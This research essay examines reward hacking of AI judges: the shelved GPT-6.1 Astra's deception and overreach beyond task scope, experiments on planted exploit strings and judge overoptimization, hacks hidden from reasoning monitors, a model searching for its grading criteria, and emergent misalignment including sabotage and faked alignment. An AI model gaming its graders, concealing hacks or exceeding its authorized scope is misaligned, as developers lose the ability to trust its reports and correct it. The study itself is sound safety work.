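In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October.

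Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and the other on how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jain also described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

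The warning about GPT-4o was an impression that conflicted with good test results, whereas the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra came from the tests themselves. Those tests covered deception, which OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat as a reason to block a release. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had also paused some Astra training for two weeks and tightened its alignment thresholds after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

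The case is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release. It is weaker evidence about AI judges, because OpenAI has not publicly traced the deception to errors in a judge.

A veto also becomes less effective if a developer keeps retraining and retesting. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing the release tests. If the developer produces five equally flawed versions and their results are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. Unless the developer finds and fixes the cause of each failure, it is then selecting models on the release tests too.

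### Correcting the judge during training

Fresh expert feedback can repair the judge, so training doesn't have to end when the policy starts to exploit it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a policy against a cheap proxy judge. Whenever the policy overoptimized, they paused training, collected expert feedback on its current answers and updated the judge before resuming.

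The "expert" was a stronger language model standing in for a person. Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans for alignment experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. In both settings, the proxy judge was built from the same model as the policy.

To find the best achievable result, the researchers trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This raised the expert's scores by 39 points on a 100-point scale for stories and by 18 for plans. They then measured what share of that gain was recovered by methods that used fewer expert grades.

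The first method changes only the judge's instructions, not its weights. A strong model reads ten examples of expert grading and writes a rubric for the judge. For stories, the researchers generated 20 candidate rubrics and combined the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 answers. If the average score had fallen significantly, the researchers stopped training and wrote new rubrics.

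The second method fine-tunes the judge to reproduce the expert's written critiques and scores. The researchers updated this judge on a schedule, every 250 to 800 steps, rather than waiting for overoptimization.

| Task | Judge update | Gain recovered | Fewer expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | None, stopped at the peak | 8% | – |
| Stories | New rubrics | Up to 35% | 50 times |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, small label budget | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
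| Stories | Fine-tuning, large label budget | 100% | 3 times |
| Plans | None, stopped at the peak | 39% | – |
| Plans | New rubrics | About 35% | 30 times |
| Plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times |

Rewriting the rubrics helped with stories, but most of the gain came by the end of the first update. For plans, rewriting them did no better than stopping training at the right time with the original judge. Most of the expert labels were used to detect overoptimization and choose between rubrics. Prompt detection was still worthwhile, because the researchers found overoptimization hard to reverse.

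Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needed the written critiques. When the judge was trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as in the large budget, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps after every update. At the small budget, a judge trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

The judge also needed feedback on answers from later in training. Ye and Benton used each of the judges from successive rounds to train a new story-writing policy from scratch. Judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round judge, whose feedback covered only the starting policy's answers, did not.

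These results count against premise 4, that weak optimization alone keeps the damage tolerable. The story runs had no KL penalty, and the policies gained most when a better judge let them train longer. Weak optimization still played some part. Even with the expert's own scores as the reward, the answers eventually became too similar, and the researchers ended training by hand. They also ran each method only once or twice. Some researchers argue that frequent feedback removes the need for a robust judge, but this experiment did not test that with human experts.

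Using human feedback would add much more work to the loop. The 50-fold reduction still leaves about 3,000 labels, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes each. The full recovery for stories took roughly 50,000 labels, which is more than 8,000 hours at that rate.

Human experts might also give worse labels than the expert models, which were considerably stronger than the policies they graded. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted most of the trained reading model's wrong answers. A judge trained on their labels would have learned to accept the same errors.

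### Exploits that pass all three safeguards

Human inspection most easily catches the exploits that a KL penalty restrains least. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, an exploit that began in 1% of answers grew to 60% of them. Reading five answers would reveal it with 99% probability, provided the reviewer recognizes it. The penalty kept an exploit that began in one in a million answers to 0.015%, so a sample of 1,000 answers would have only a 14% chance of containing a case.

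People can also improve early stopping by noticing flaws that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical experiment, for example, a physician who read the answer that buried the advice to call 911 would have had a reason to stop the run.

An exploit can get past all three safeguards if the reference model already produces it fairly often, the second judge overrates it too, and it looks good to a person. The policy can then adopt it at a small KL divergence, the gold score gives no signal to stop, and reviewers approve. Flattery and well-argued wrong answers are the most likely examples. They are hard to correct with new labels because the expert labelers may like them too.

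Exploits that appear only on unusual prompts are another danger. Suppose a policy uses the one-in-a-million exploit every time, but only on a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the total. This adds 0.014 nats to its average KL divergence, so a cap on the average would hardly restrict it. A broad benchmark score would move by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little to trigger early stopping. A reviewer reading 1,000 random answers would have a 37% chance of seeing no examples of it. A KL penalty offers more protection than a cap here, because the optimal policy under a penalty depends on the exploit's reward and rarity on each prompt separately.

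Such a rare failure can still affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the company withdrew the GPT-4o update. If each sent one prompt a week, a failure on 0.1% of prompts would occur 500,000 times a week.

Reviewers could find these cases more easily by sampling from hard prompts, where Lyu and colleagues found all their cases of exploitation, or from answers whose scores rose unusually fast, instead of from all answers. If an exploit appears in 10% of such a group, a random sample of 29 answers from it has a 95% chance of including a case. Choosing examples this way may not make labels more useful for correcting the judge. When Ye and Benton chose examples for new rubrics based on the judge's inconsistency or its disagreement with the expert, the updated judge agreed with the expert no better than when they chose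 examples at random.

Targeted sampling does not help with wrong answers that convince the reviewer. For those, developers need a check that persuasive writing cannot influence, such as the full set of unit tests that exposed the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' study.

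## How strongly developers optimize against AI judges, and why exploits may be rare anyway

Outsiders can rarely check premise 3 of the weak-optimization claim, that commercial training optimizes only weakly. For a given model, they would need to know the KL coefficient β, how many training steps used the judge's scores, and whether the developer updated the judge or noticed exploitation. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, have published some of this information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published much less.

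### What DeepSeek and Moonshot disclose

An early case is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. On questions without checkable answers, DeepSeek had the model vote on the quality of answers and used the votes as feedback. The training objective included a KL penalty, but DeepSeek did not report its coefficient or the number of training steps.

DeepSeek disclosed more about R1, its 2025 reasoning model, whose helpfulness reward came from a reward model fitted to DeepSeek-V3's comparisons of answers. An AI judge therefore supplied the preferences. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit them. The KL coefficient β was only 0.001. DeepSeek also periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy, so the KL penalty did not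 keep the policy near its starting point. This is the best published evidence for premise 3, but it suggests that early stopping, not KL regularization, limited exploitation.

Moonshot relies more on keeping the judge up to date. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI's announcement of its 2025 model, describes a policy that acts as its own critic, scoring answers against rubrics on tasks that no program can check, such as writing a research report. Moonshot keeps updating the critic with the policy's latest answers to tasks that a program can check, to keep its judgments accurate as the policy changes. Those tasks are mostly math, coding and the like, so the updates may do little to correct the critic's errors about essays. Moonshot also used the rubrics to instruct the critic to reject opening compliments and sentences explaining why an answer is good. Such explanations resemble the self-praise that Wang,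 Shi and colleagues saw spread through their policy's answers. The announcement gives no KL coefficient or step count.

For K2.5, the 2026 successor to K2, Moonshot used generative reward models, which are AI judges that write out an evaluation, to score qualities such as helpfulness. The training objective included a KL regularizer that Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) later adopted in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. This regularizer compares the updated policy with the recent version that wrote the answers, not with the reference model from before reinforcement learning. It therefore limits the size of each update but not the total drift, since many small updates can add up to a large KL divergence. An outsider who learns only that a developer "uses KL regularization" cannot tell which of these models the policy is compared with.

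Moonshot AI's web page *Kimi K2.5* also describes an exploit. To teach the model to divide a task among copies of itself, called subagents, Moonshot rewarded it for starting them. A model can earn that reward by starting many subagents without dividing the work usefully. Moonshot added a second reward for subtasks that the subagents finished. Moonshot had designed the flawed reward by hand, so this isn't a case of judge exploitation. But if Moonshot saw this exploit in its own runs, its optimization was strong enough to find at least one loophole.

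### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose

None of these three companies appears to have published a KL coefficient, the number of training steps it runs against an AI judge, or a measured KL divergence for its current models. OpenAI wrote that it combined several weighted reward signals in the GPT-4o update, but it did not give the weights. Premise 3 is therefore untested for the systems that matter most to the claim.

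The companies have published somewhat more about exploitation. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's commercial model tried to game its grading during training, in cases Google considers rare. "Grading" can mean an AI judge, a set of unit tests or a mixture, so the finding bears on AI judges only loosely.

How rare exploits look depends on how the developer searches for them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run, not part of any production model, in which training also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the first figure tracks the number of hacks, every 100 hacks became 126, and the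 unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned in the reasoning would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have shown a decline. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

Anthropic has searched the model's internal activity as well as its text. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in the top 1% for internal activity associated with concepts such as reward hacking and deception. In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. The list of flagged episodes does not show how often the model behaves this way, or establish that it gained any reward by doing so.

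Outsiders could measure optimization strength directly if developers released two versions of a model, one from just before reinforcement learning and one from after it. They would sample answers from the later version, compute each answer's log-probability under both versions, and average the differences to estimate the KL divergence. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, announces the release of the finished model's weights, which supplies the later of the two versions needed.

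### Planting exploits to test whether rarity protects

Premise 4 is that weak optimization alone has kept the damage tolerable. A rival explanation is that the starting policy almost never produces answers that exploit the judge, so training has almost none to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues tested this by changing how often a policy produced known exploits while keeping the judge and training settings the same.

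They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on math problems with whole-number answers. An AI judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program also checked the answers, but the model never received its results. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 answers, with no KL penalty.

The exploits were 14 kinds of answer with no content, such as a lone "{", a fake system notice or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The unmodified policy produced one of them about once in 9,200 answers. To raise that rate, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploit strings. They made three versions of the policy, and each string made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. A string that the judge readily accepted could therefore be rare in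 one version and common in another.

Counted in expected rewarded copies per step, a string's exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times a$$

Here $p$ is how often the policy produces the string and $a$ is how often the judge wrongly accepts it, both measured before training. The researchers counted a string as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

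Exposure identified the first exploited string in all 12 runs with exploitation, while the policy's own rate alone identified it in only two. In the 36 main runs, policies exploited no string with an exposure below 1.92.

Exposure also predicted the timing. Strings collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they took over, so strings that earned rewards faster took over sooner. The fitted rule was close to

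$$\text{steps until exploitation} \approx \frac{280}{\text{exposure}}$$

In the main runs, exploit strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than accidental contamination would. The researchers therefore ran six more tests, each with only two strings that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one string was more common but the judge accepted the other more often. They recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

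| Planted string | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Claim that an advanced method confirms the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, step 60 |
| Claim that a proof exists, with no proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Claim that a proof exists, with no proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, step 60 |
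| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

All six predictions were right. The first two pairs show that the policy may not first exploit the string the judge accepts most often. In the third pair, the more common string lost because the judge usually rejected it.

These results help explain why policies in *From Accuracy to Robustness* exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate model it came from. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against each judge, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in one.

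Exposure predicts only which exploit spreads first. In three of the four runs with the first two kinds of pair, the string that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the one that had spread first. Once most answers contain one exploit, a second spreads if the judge accepts it more reliably and the policy still sometimes produces it.

Repairing a single flaw also helped little when other strings were common. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one string. In two runs they blocked the string that the judge accepted most often, and the winner didn't change. When they blocked the winner itself, another string took over only 10 or 20 steps later than before. This weakens the suggestion that developers have stayed safe by patching their judges one exploit at a time, at least where the policy already produces several exploits.

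### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues split the problems into a hard set and an easy set by how often the untrained policy solved them. It solved the hard problems 16.6% of the time and the easy ones 76.1% of the time. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even strings with exposures of 9.4 did not spread.

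GRPO causes much of this difference, because it rewards an answer for beating the others in its group. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If an exploit is the only one of the eight answers that the judge accepts, its advantage is 2.5. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.35, and the exploit gains no more than the correct solutions accepted with it. In the runs, the vulnerable judges at first accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. This accounts for the 2.6-fold difference in advantage described earlier.

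To spread, an exploit also has to win acceptance more often than the policy's ordinary answers. Suppose a judge accepts some string 69% of the time. On hard problems, where the judge accepts 21% of all answers, writing the string helps a lot. On easy problems, where it accepts 65%, writing the string is hardly better than trying to solve the problem, and the average advantage from writing it is about 14 times smaller. In one run, the judge accepted a fake system notice 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary answers 26% of the time, and the notice did not spread even though the policy produced it often.

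The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Removing the division by the standard deviation from the algorithm would reduce the effect, but accepted answers on hard problems would still have about twice the advantage of those on easy ones.

### What the control runs imply for premise 4

The most useful comparison for premise 4 is between planted and unplanted policies. Lyu and colleagues trained three planted policies on hard problems against their most vulnerable judge, and all three exploited it. They then repeated the runs with three policies fine-tuned on the same correct answers but without exploit strings, using the same judge, number of steps and learning rate, and again no KL penalty. None of these policies exploited the judge within 300 steps.

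Both groups trained for the same length of time without a KL penalty, so neither early stopping nor a KL penalty can explain why only one group failed. The difference came from how often the starting policy produced the exploits. Short training without a KL penalty can therefore be safe even against a very flawed judge, so "only" in the weak-optimization claim is too strong.

The planted runs were probably optimized more strongly if optimization strength is measured by KL divergence instead of steps, because a policy has to move far from the reference model to adopt a rare exploit. A defender of the claim could cite this, but the divergence would largely be a result of the exploitation, so it wouldn't independently measure the cause.

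A stronger objection is that 300 steps is itself short training. A rare exploit needs many steps to be rewarded often enough for the model to learn it, so rarity and early stopping together protect against it. Goel and colleagues' research-plan model may have benefited from both, since they trained it without a KL penalty but used the version from step 100. On this view, the protection requires both weak optimization and rarity. The experiment is consistent with that, but not with weak optimization being enough by itself.

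### Exploits that spread without planting

The rarity explanation fits contentless strings unusually well because they replace the whole answer, and a judge that only marks answers right or wrong does not reward a partial exploit. But many judge biases involve features that a policy can add to an otherwise good answer, and graded scores can reward each small addition.

Baldo and colleagues saw such features spread without anyone planting them. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps of 512 answers, about a third more answers than in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. The two tasks were writing a counselor's next reply to a patient and writing short stories. The rewards came from reward models fitted to human preferences rather than an AI judge's, but a policy can exploit both kinds in much the same way.

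In both tasks the reward kept rising while scores on an outside benchmark fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the story run, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Even a rare behavior can appear often enough for a model to learn it. If one reply in 200 begins with "Okay", a batch of 512 contains two or three such replies, and training can reinforce the opening whenever they score well. An exploit that appears once in 9,200 answers would be absent from most batches. The rarity explanation therefore applies much better to strange strings than to habits of style, which are common in ordinary text.

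The same study provides another comparison at a fixed training length. In a method called Dynalize, a large language model read 32 answers and their scores every five steps, looked for suspicious habits in the high-scoring ones, and wrote at most one new penalty. A smaller AI judge then checked every answer against the list, and each match cost half a point of reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model's score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties matched}$$

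The policy trained this way finished at 3.80 for counseling and 60.5 for stories. Both scores are higher than the best checkpoint of the ordinary runs, so stopping those runs at the right time would not have matched them. Unlike the blocked strings in Lyu and colleagues' runs, these penalties kept up with new exploits. The results are a different kind of evidence against premise 4, because the two policies trained for equally long and the one with the better reward performed better.

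### Longer training and more capable policies

The timing rule gives a rough estimate of how long rarity could protect a policy. If the judge accepted every contentless answer that the unplanted policy produced, their combined exposure would be about 0.028 rewards per step. The rule then predicts exploitation after roughly 10,000 steps, compared with 40 to 60 in the table above. This prediction is far outside the range that Lyu and colleagues tested, and it assumes batches of 256 answers. Nobody has tested how the rule changes with much larger batches. Still, it suggests that the protection is temporary but would far outlast a run like R1's 400 steps on preference rewards.

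The estimate would be much shorter if the delay grew only with the logarithm of an exploit's rarity. An exploit 200 times rarer would then take only about twice as long to appear. Lyu and colleagues tried a formula of this kind, and it correlated less closely with the timing than exposure did (0.73 against 0.84). The unplanted runs are also evidence against it, since it would predict exploitation well before step 300.

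In experiments by Liu and colleagues, longer training seems to have let a Llama policy learn an exploit that was rare at the start. It took 700 to 1,000 steps before refusals based on invented rules sharply raised the policy's gold score. The judge gave graded scores, so the policy could have learned the strategy piece by piece, with each piece raising its score a little. If so, how often the starting policy produces the full exploit is a poor guide to how long the exploit will take to emerge.

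A more capable policy solves more problems honestly, and an exploit gains little on problems the policy usually solves. But under GRPO, a group of answers that all pass provides no training signal, so developers have a reason to move to harder problems as the policy improves. This returns the policy to the conditions in which Lyu and colleagues found all their cases of exploitation.

A capable policy may also look for exploits on purpose, whereas the exposure calculation assumes it finds them by chance at a fixed rate. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, searched the file system for grading criteria while working on a task. A policy that can work out what its grader rewards may produce a suitable exploit far more often than random sampling would suggest. Stronger judges offset this by accepting fewer exploits. If the policy produces an exploit 100 times as often and the judge accepts it a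 hundredth as often, exposure does not change.

Cheating may not always increase as models become more capable. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better judges, cleaner training data or training aimed at reducing cheating could explain this. The report does not show how the same models would behave if developers trained them much longer against a flawed judge.

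A change in training data can remove the protection even if the policy is no more capable and the judge, β and the number of steps stay the same. Lyu and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code*, an experiment in which exploits made up only about 1% of the examples a model imitated but still resurfaced during reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune on answers written by other models, and some of those models may have learned to exploit the judges they were trained against.

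Developers can check for known exploits before training by sampling the starting policy and testing the judge. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for each combination of policy and problem set. If an exploit appears in none of them, its exposure is at most 0.19 with 95% confidence, and by the timing rule exploitation should start no earlier than about step 1,500. The same assurance for 10,000 steps would require about 27,000 samples. The check covers only exploits that someone has listed, and a larger policy may find others.

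## Whether a judge must be robust or only accurate near the current model

A developer who wants to train longer against an AI judge can try to build one that no optimizer can fool, or can keep correcting an ordinary judge so that it stays accurate on the policy's current outputs. If regular correction is enough, the weak-optimization claim matters much less, because a long run can be split into many short ones, each against a freshly corrected judge.

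### Two standards of accuracy

Let $J(y)$ be the judge's score for answer $y$ and $V(y)$ its true quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *Global robustness* means that the error $|J(y)-V(y)|$ stays below some small ε for every answer a strong optimizer could find. *Local accuracy* means that the average error stays below ε on the answers the current policy produces:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\,|J_t(y)-V(y)| \le \varepsilon$$

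The subscript $t$ marks the stage of training, since both the policy and the judge change. A judge that accepts a lone "{" as a math solution is not globally robust, but it can still be locally accurate while the policy almost never gives that answer.

A judge that is accurate near the current model can become less accurate as the policy changes. If its average error was $\varepsilon$ at the last check and no answer has since become more than $c$ times as likely, its average error is now at most $c\,\varepsilon$. An error of 0.02 can therefore grow to at most 0.1 when $c$ is 5. When $c$ is 50, the bound is 1, which is already the largest possible error on a scale from 0 to 1.

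The factor $c$ also limits how fast a rare exploit can spread. Suppose $c$ is 10 between checks and the exploit starts in one answer in a million. After four rounds it appears in at most 1% of answers, and it would take at least two more rounds to appear in all of them. A reviewer who reads 300 answers per round and can recognize the exploit would probably catch it before then.

A KL penalty can enforce such a limit if the developer measures divergence from the last policy that people checked. With scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty of weight β, the optimal policy makes no answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the checked policy. Holding that factor to 10 requires a β of about 0.43. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so with weaker penalties the developer has to rely on checking often.

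Even without any training, a judge's accuracy on a small sample may not carry over to other cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions the developers tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched 51.9% of the time. If the full set includes the 15 tuning cases, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. A developer who relies on local accuracy therefore has to measure it on answers that weren't used to correct the judge.

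### Gleave's case for robustness

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Adam Gleave argued that local corrections would probably not be enough. His argument concerns any "main" system that developers train or check using a "helper" system, such as an AI judge.

The argument starts from the premise that learned systems are exploitable. In 2013, researchers described tiny image changes that fool classifiers, and nearly a decade of work on defenses had not solved the problem. Gleave's team had also attacked the Go program KataGo. Their attacker used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games. This is striking because a Go program learns mainly to resist opponents. Letting KataGo search further ahead defeated an early attack, but a later one still won 76% of games when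 KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

The next premise is that training rewards the main system for exploiting its overseer. A policy trained to raise a judge's score gains from the judge's mistakes as much as from better answers. Simple optimization methods find many exploits, so the policy need not be clever or intend to deceive. An attacker that started from random play was decisively beating the Go program KataGo after 0.3% of KataGo's training time. Hardening KataGo against attack raised this figure to 6%.

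Gleave concludes that RLHF and most scalable oversight methods share the weakness. In a table of admittedly subjective ratings, both have a "high" risk of exploitation because the main system learns to maximize the helper's output. Imitating human examples and using tools that only audit a finished model have lower ratings. Scalable oversight is meant to stop a model from tricking people, but it does not help with an answer that fools both the person and the overseer.

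The post gives a 20% chance that researchers solve this problem before AI transforms the world, 45% that they solve it afterwards and 35% that they never do. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. Gleave therefore favors alignment methods that still work when some of their parts are vulnerable.

Evidence from reward models supports the first premise. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that reliably found poor answers that even a 340-billion-parameter reward model scored highly. Adding those answers to the reward model's training data made it more robust. But an attacker built to find bad answers is a harsher test than ordinary training, which rewards good answers too. Lyu and colleagues' unplanted policies did not exploit a very flawed judge in 300 steps. KataGo also stayed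 fixed while it was attacked, whereas a developer can correct a judge between rounds.

### Poor robustness as a cost in labels

In the comments under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, one reader objected that RLHF does not need a robust reward model. When the policy learns to exploit the reward model, people see the exploit in the answers they review and mark it down. The reward model learns from their labels, and training continues. The policy may then find another exploit, but each round of labels allows a little more optimization. A less robust reward model needs more rounds, so on this view poor robustness only increases the number of labels needed.

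According to the commenter, the reward model only has to capture what people want among the answers the policy currently gives, and the commenter never expected this process to make it right about everything. KL penalties help by slowing the policy's changes between rounds, and if labels arrive late, quality drops somewhat and then recovers. The commenter thought the same reasoning applied to debate and other forms of scalable oversight.

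The commenter also pointed to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on human comparisons with no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected this would only hide the problem inside the policy. Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in quality with such methods, which supports Gleave's suspicion.

Gleave accepted much of the reply but thought the number of labels required could be enormous. That number depends on how well the reward model generalizes from each correction. Suppose exploits are combinations of 20 features, each present or absent. A reward model that learns which features to discount might need about 20 corrections, but one that needs a separate correction for every combination could require over a million. In that case, developers might as well have people score the answers directly.

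The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests why collecting fresh labels as the policy changes might reduce the number of comparisons needed. In their model, M comparisons support a KL divergence of roughly log M. If all the comparisons cover the starting policy's answers, each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many, so 12 nats would take about 163,000. Three rounds of 55 comparisons, each on the latest policy's answers, could support three moves of 4 nats. This illustration is rough because it ignores constants and KL divergences do not simply add up.

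Ye and Benton's small-scale experiments with updated judges support the commenter, though their "expert" was a model much stronger than the policy.

Gleave also proposed a way to avoid rewarding an exploit for long. The developer trains the policy against the current reward model, collects human feedback on its answers and updates the reward model. The developer then returns the policy to its earlier checkpoint and trains it again, so the final policy never learns from the old reward model's mistaken rewards. This would need more labels than ordinary RLHF, and Gleave suggested measuring the effect of poor robustness by the number of extra labels. The commenter thought only the number of labels was at stake and asked what safety benefit the method would bring.

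### Whether labels can keep up with more capable models

The two disagreed most about what happens when models have to exceed human skill, the subject of premise 5 of the weak-optimization claim. Gleave thought RLHF needed few labels in 2023 because it mostly brought out abilities the model already had. He expected that teaching a model to outperform every person in its training data would take far more reinforcement learning. People could not label answers fast enough, so developers would rely on the reward model for longer stretches and the policy would exploit it.

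The commenter doubted that so much extra training was needed. Predicting what people write may require a model to be smarter than the writers, so bringing out abilities it already has could be enough to exceed human level. The commenter also believed that larger models need fewer labels and saw no reason for that trend to reverse.

Developers' later disclosures partly support both views. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning for much longer than RLHF usually needs, as Gleave expected, but it used preference rewards only in the last part of the run. When a program can check the answer, developers can train a model past human skill without human or AI judges. The disagreement remains unresolved for work like research plans and medical advice, which no program can fully check.

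For such work, accurate labels may matter more than fast ones. The commenter said explicitly that the argument requires reviewers whom the policy cannot fool. The trained models in Wen and colleagues' study did fool their reviewers, and more frequent labels from those reviewers would not have corrected a judge. Local accuracy therefore requires a source of judgment more reliable than the judge on the policy's latest answers.

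Gleave suggested that an overseer might get around this by learning to answer "I don't know" when an input is confusing or looks like an attack. Methods such as debate could then settle those cases. Detecting attacks is also unsolved, but Gleave thought it might be much easier than resisting them all.

### What "tolerable" means at low and high stakes

The commenter was assuming a *low-stakes* setting, where no single mistake does much damage and developers have time to correct a pattern of mistakes, so average performance is what matters. Good average performance is not enough in a *high-stakes* setting, where a single failure is unacceptable.

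Suppose an AI agent writes reports and runs commands on a company's servers. Its judge favors long reports, so the agent's reports are correct but wordy. In one of every 100,000 cases, the judge also approves an unsafe command, such as one that deletes the only copy of a database.

The wordiness is a low-stakes error. It is tolerable if the agent's reports are still better overall than before training, and the developer can correct the judge next month. In this case, the judge only needs to be accurate near the current model.

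For the unsafe command, the question is how likely the agent is to cause even one disaster while in use. If the company accepts a total risk of δ over N commands, the failure rate per command must be no higher than about

$$\frac{\delta}{N}$$

Keeping the risk of an unsafe command to 1% over a million commands requires a rate of one in 100 million. The judge's rate of one in 100,000 is 1,000 times too high and would lead to about ten unsafe commands. This error hardly changes the judge's average accuracy, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 cases has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

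Frequent checks do not solve this. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe commands is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 cases and find no failures. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, and the result would apply only to the policy they tested. If the judge scores unsafe commands 0.5 higher than safe ones, further training at β = 0.1 could raise the rate from one in 100,000 to about one in 700. If it scores them the same, its scores would not push training to make unsafe commands more common, but one in 100,000 is still too many.

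When the stakes are high, the judge therefore needs something closer to global robustness, but only against catastrophic errors. It can still overrate long reports. It can also reject some safe commands, because that does much less harm than approving a disastrous one. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, a 2022 experiment with a filter for descriptions of injuries, found that the filter could be set very conservatively without making the generated text worse. But training the filter on people's attempts to fool it did not eliminate failures, although the remaining ones were less egregious.

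The commenter agreed that a reward model that never approves a terrible output would be valuable in high-stakes settings, because developers could use it to block actions after training. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different settings in mind, since weak optimization can make judge biases tolerable for the reports without making them tolerable for the commands.

### Whether exploitation trains something worse

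Calling an error low-stakes assumes that its effects don't spread. The commenter thought that exploiting a reward model was harmless in this sense because it makes the product somewhat worse, appears early since it takes little skill, and gives companies a commercial reason to fix it.

Gleave's main worry was instead that rewarding an exploit may strengthen some part of the model that works against the developer's aims. When the developer later penalizes the behavior, training might remove that part or make it harder to detect. In the second case, correcting the judge would not fully undo the damage.

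The best-known evidence for this worry is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which trained models on the company's own coding tasks, where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through any flaw in the grading, whether the grader is an AI judge or a program. One trick ended the program before the tests ran, and another made every comparison come out as equal. The models learned about the tricks from the prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents that described them.

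The models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and only pretended to accept their training. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training leads to broad misbehavior like this.

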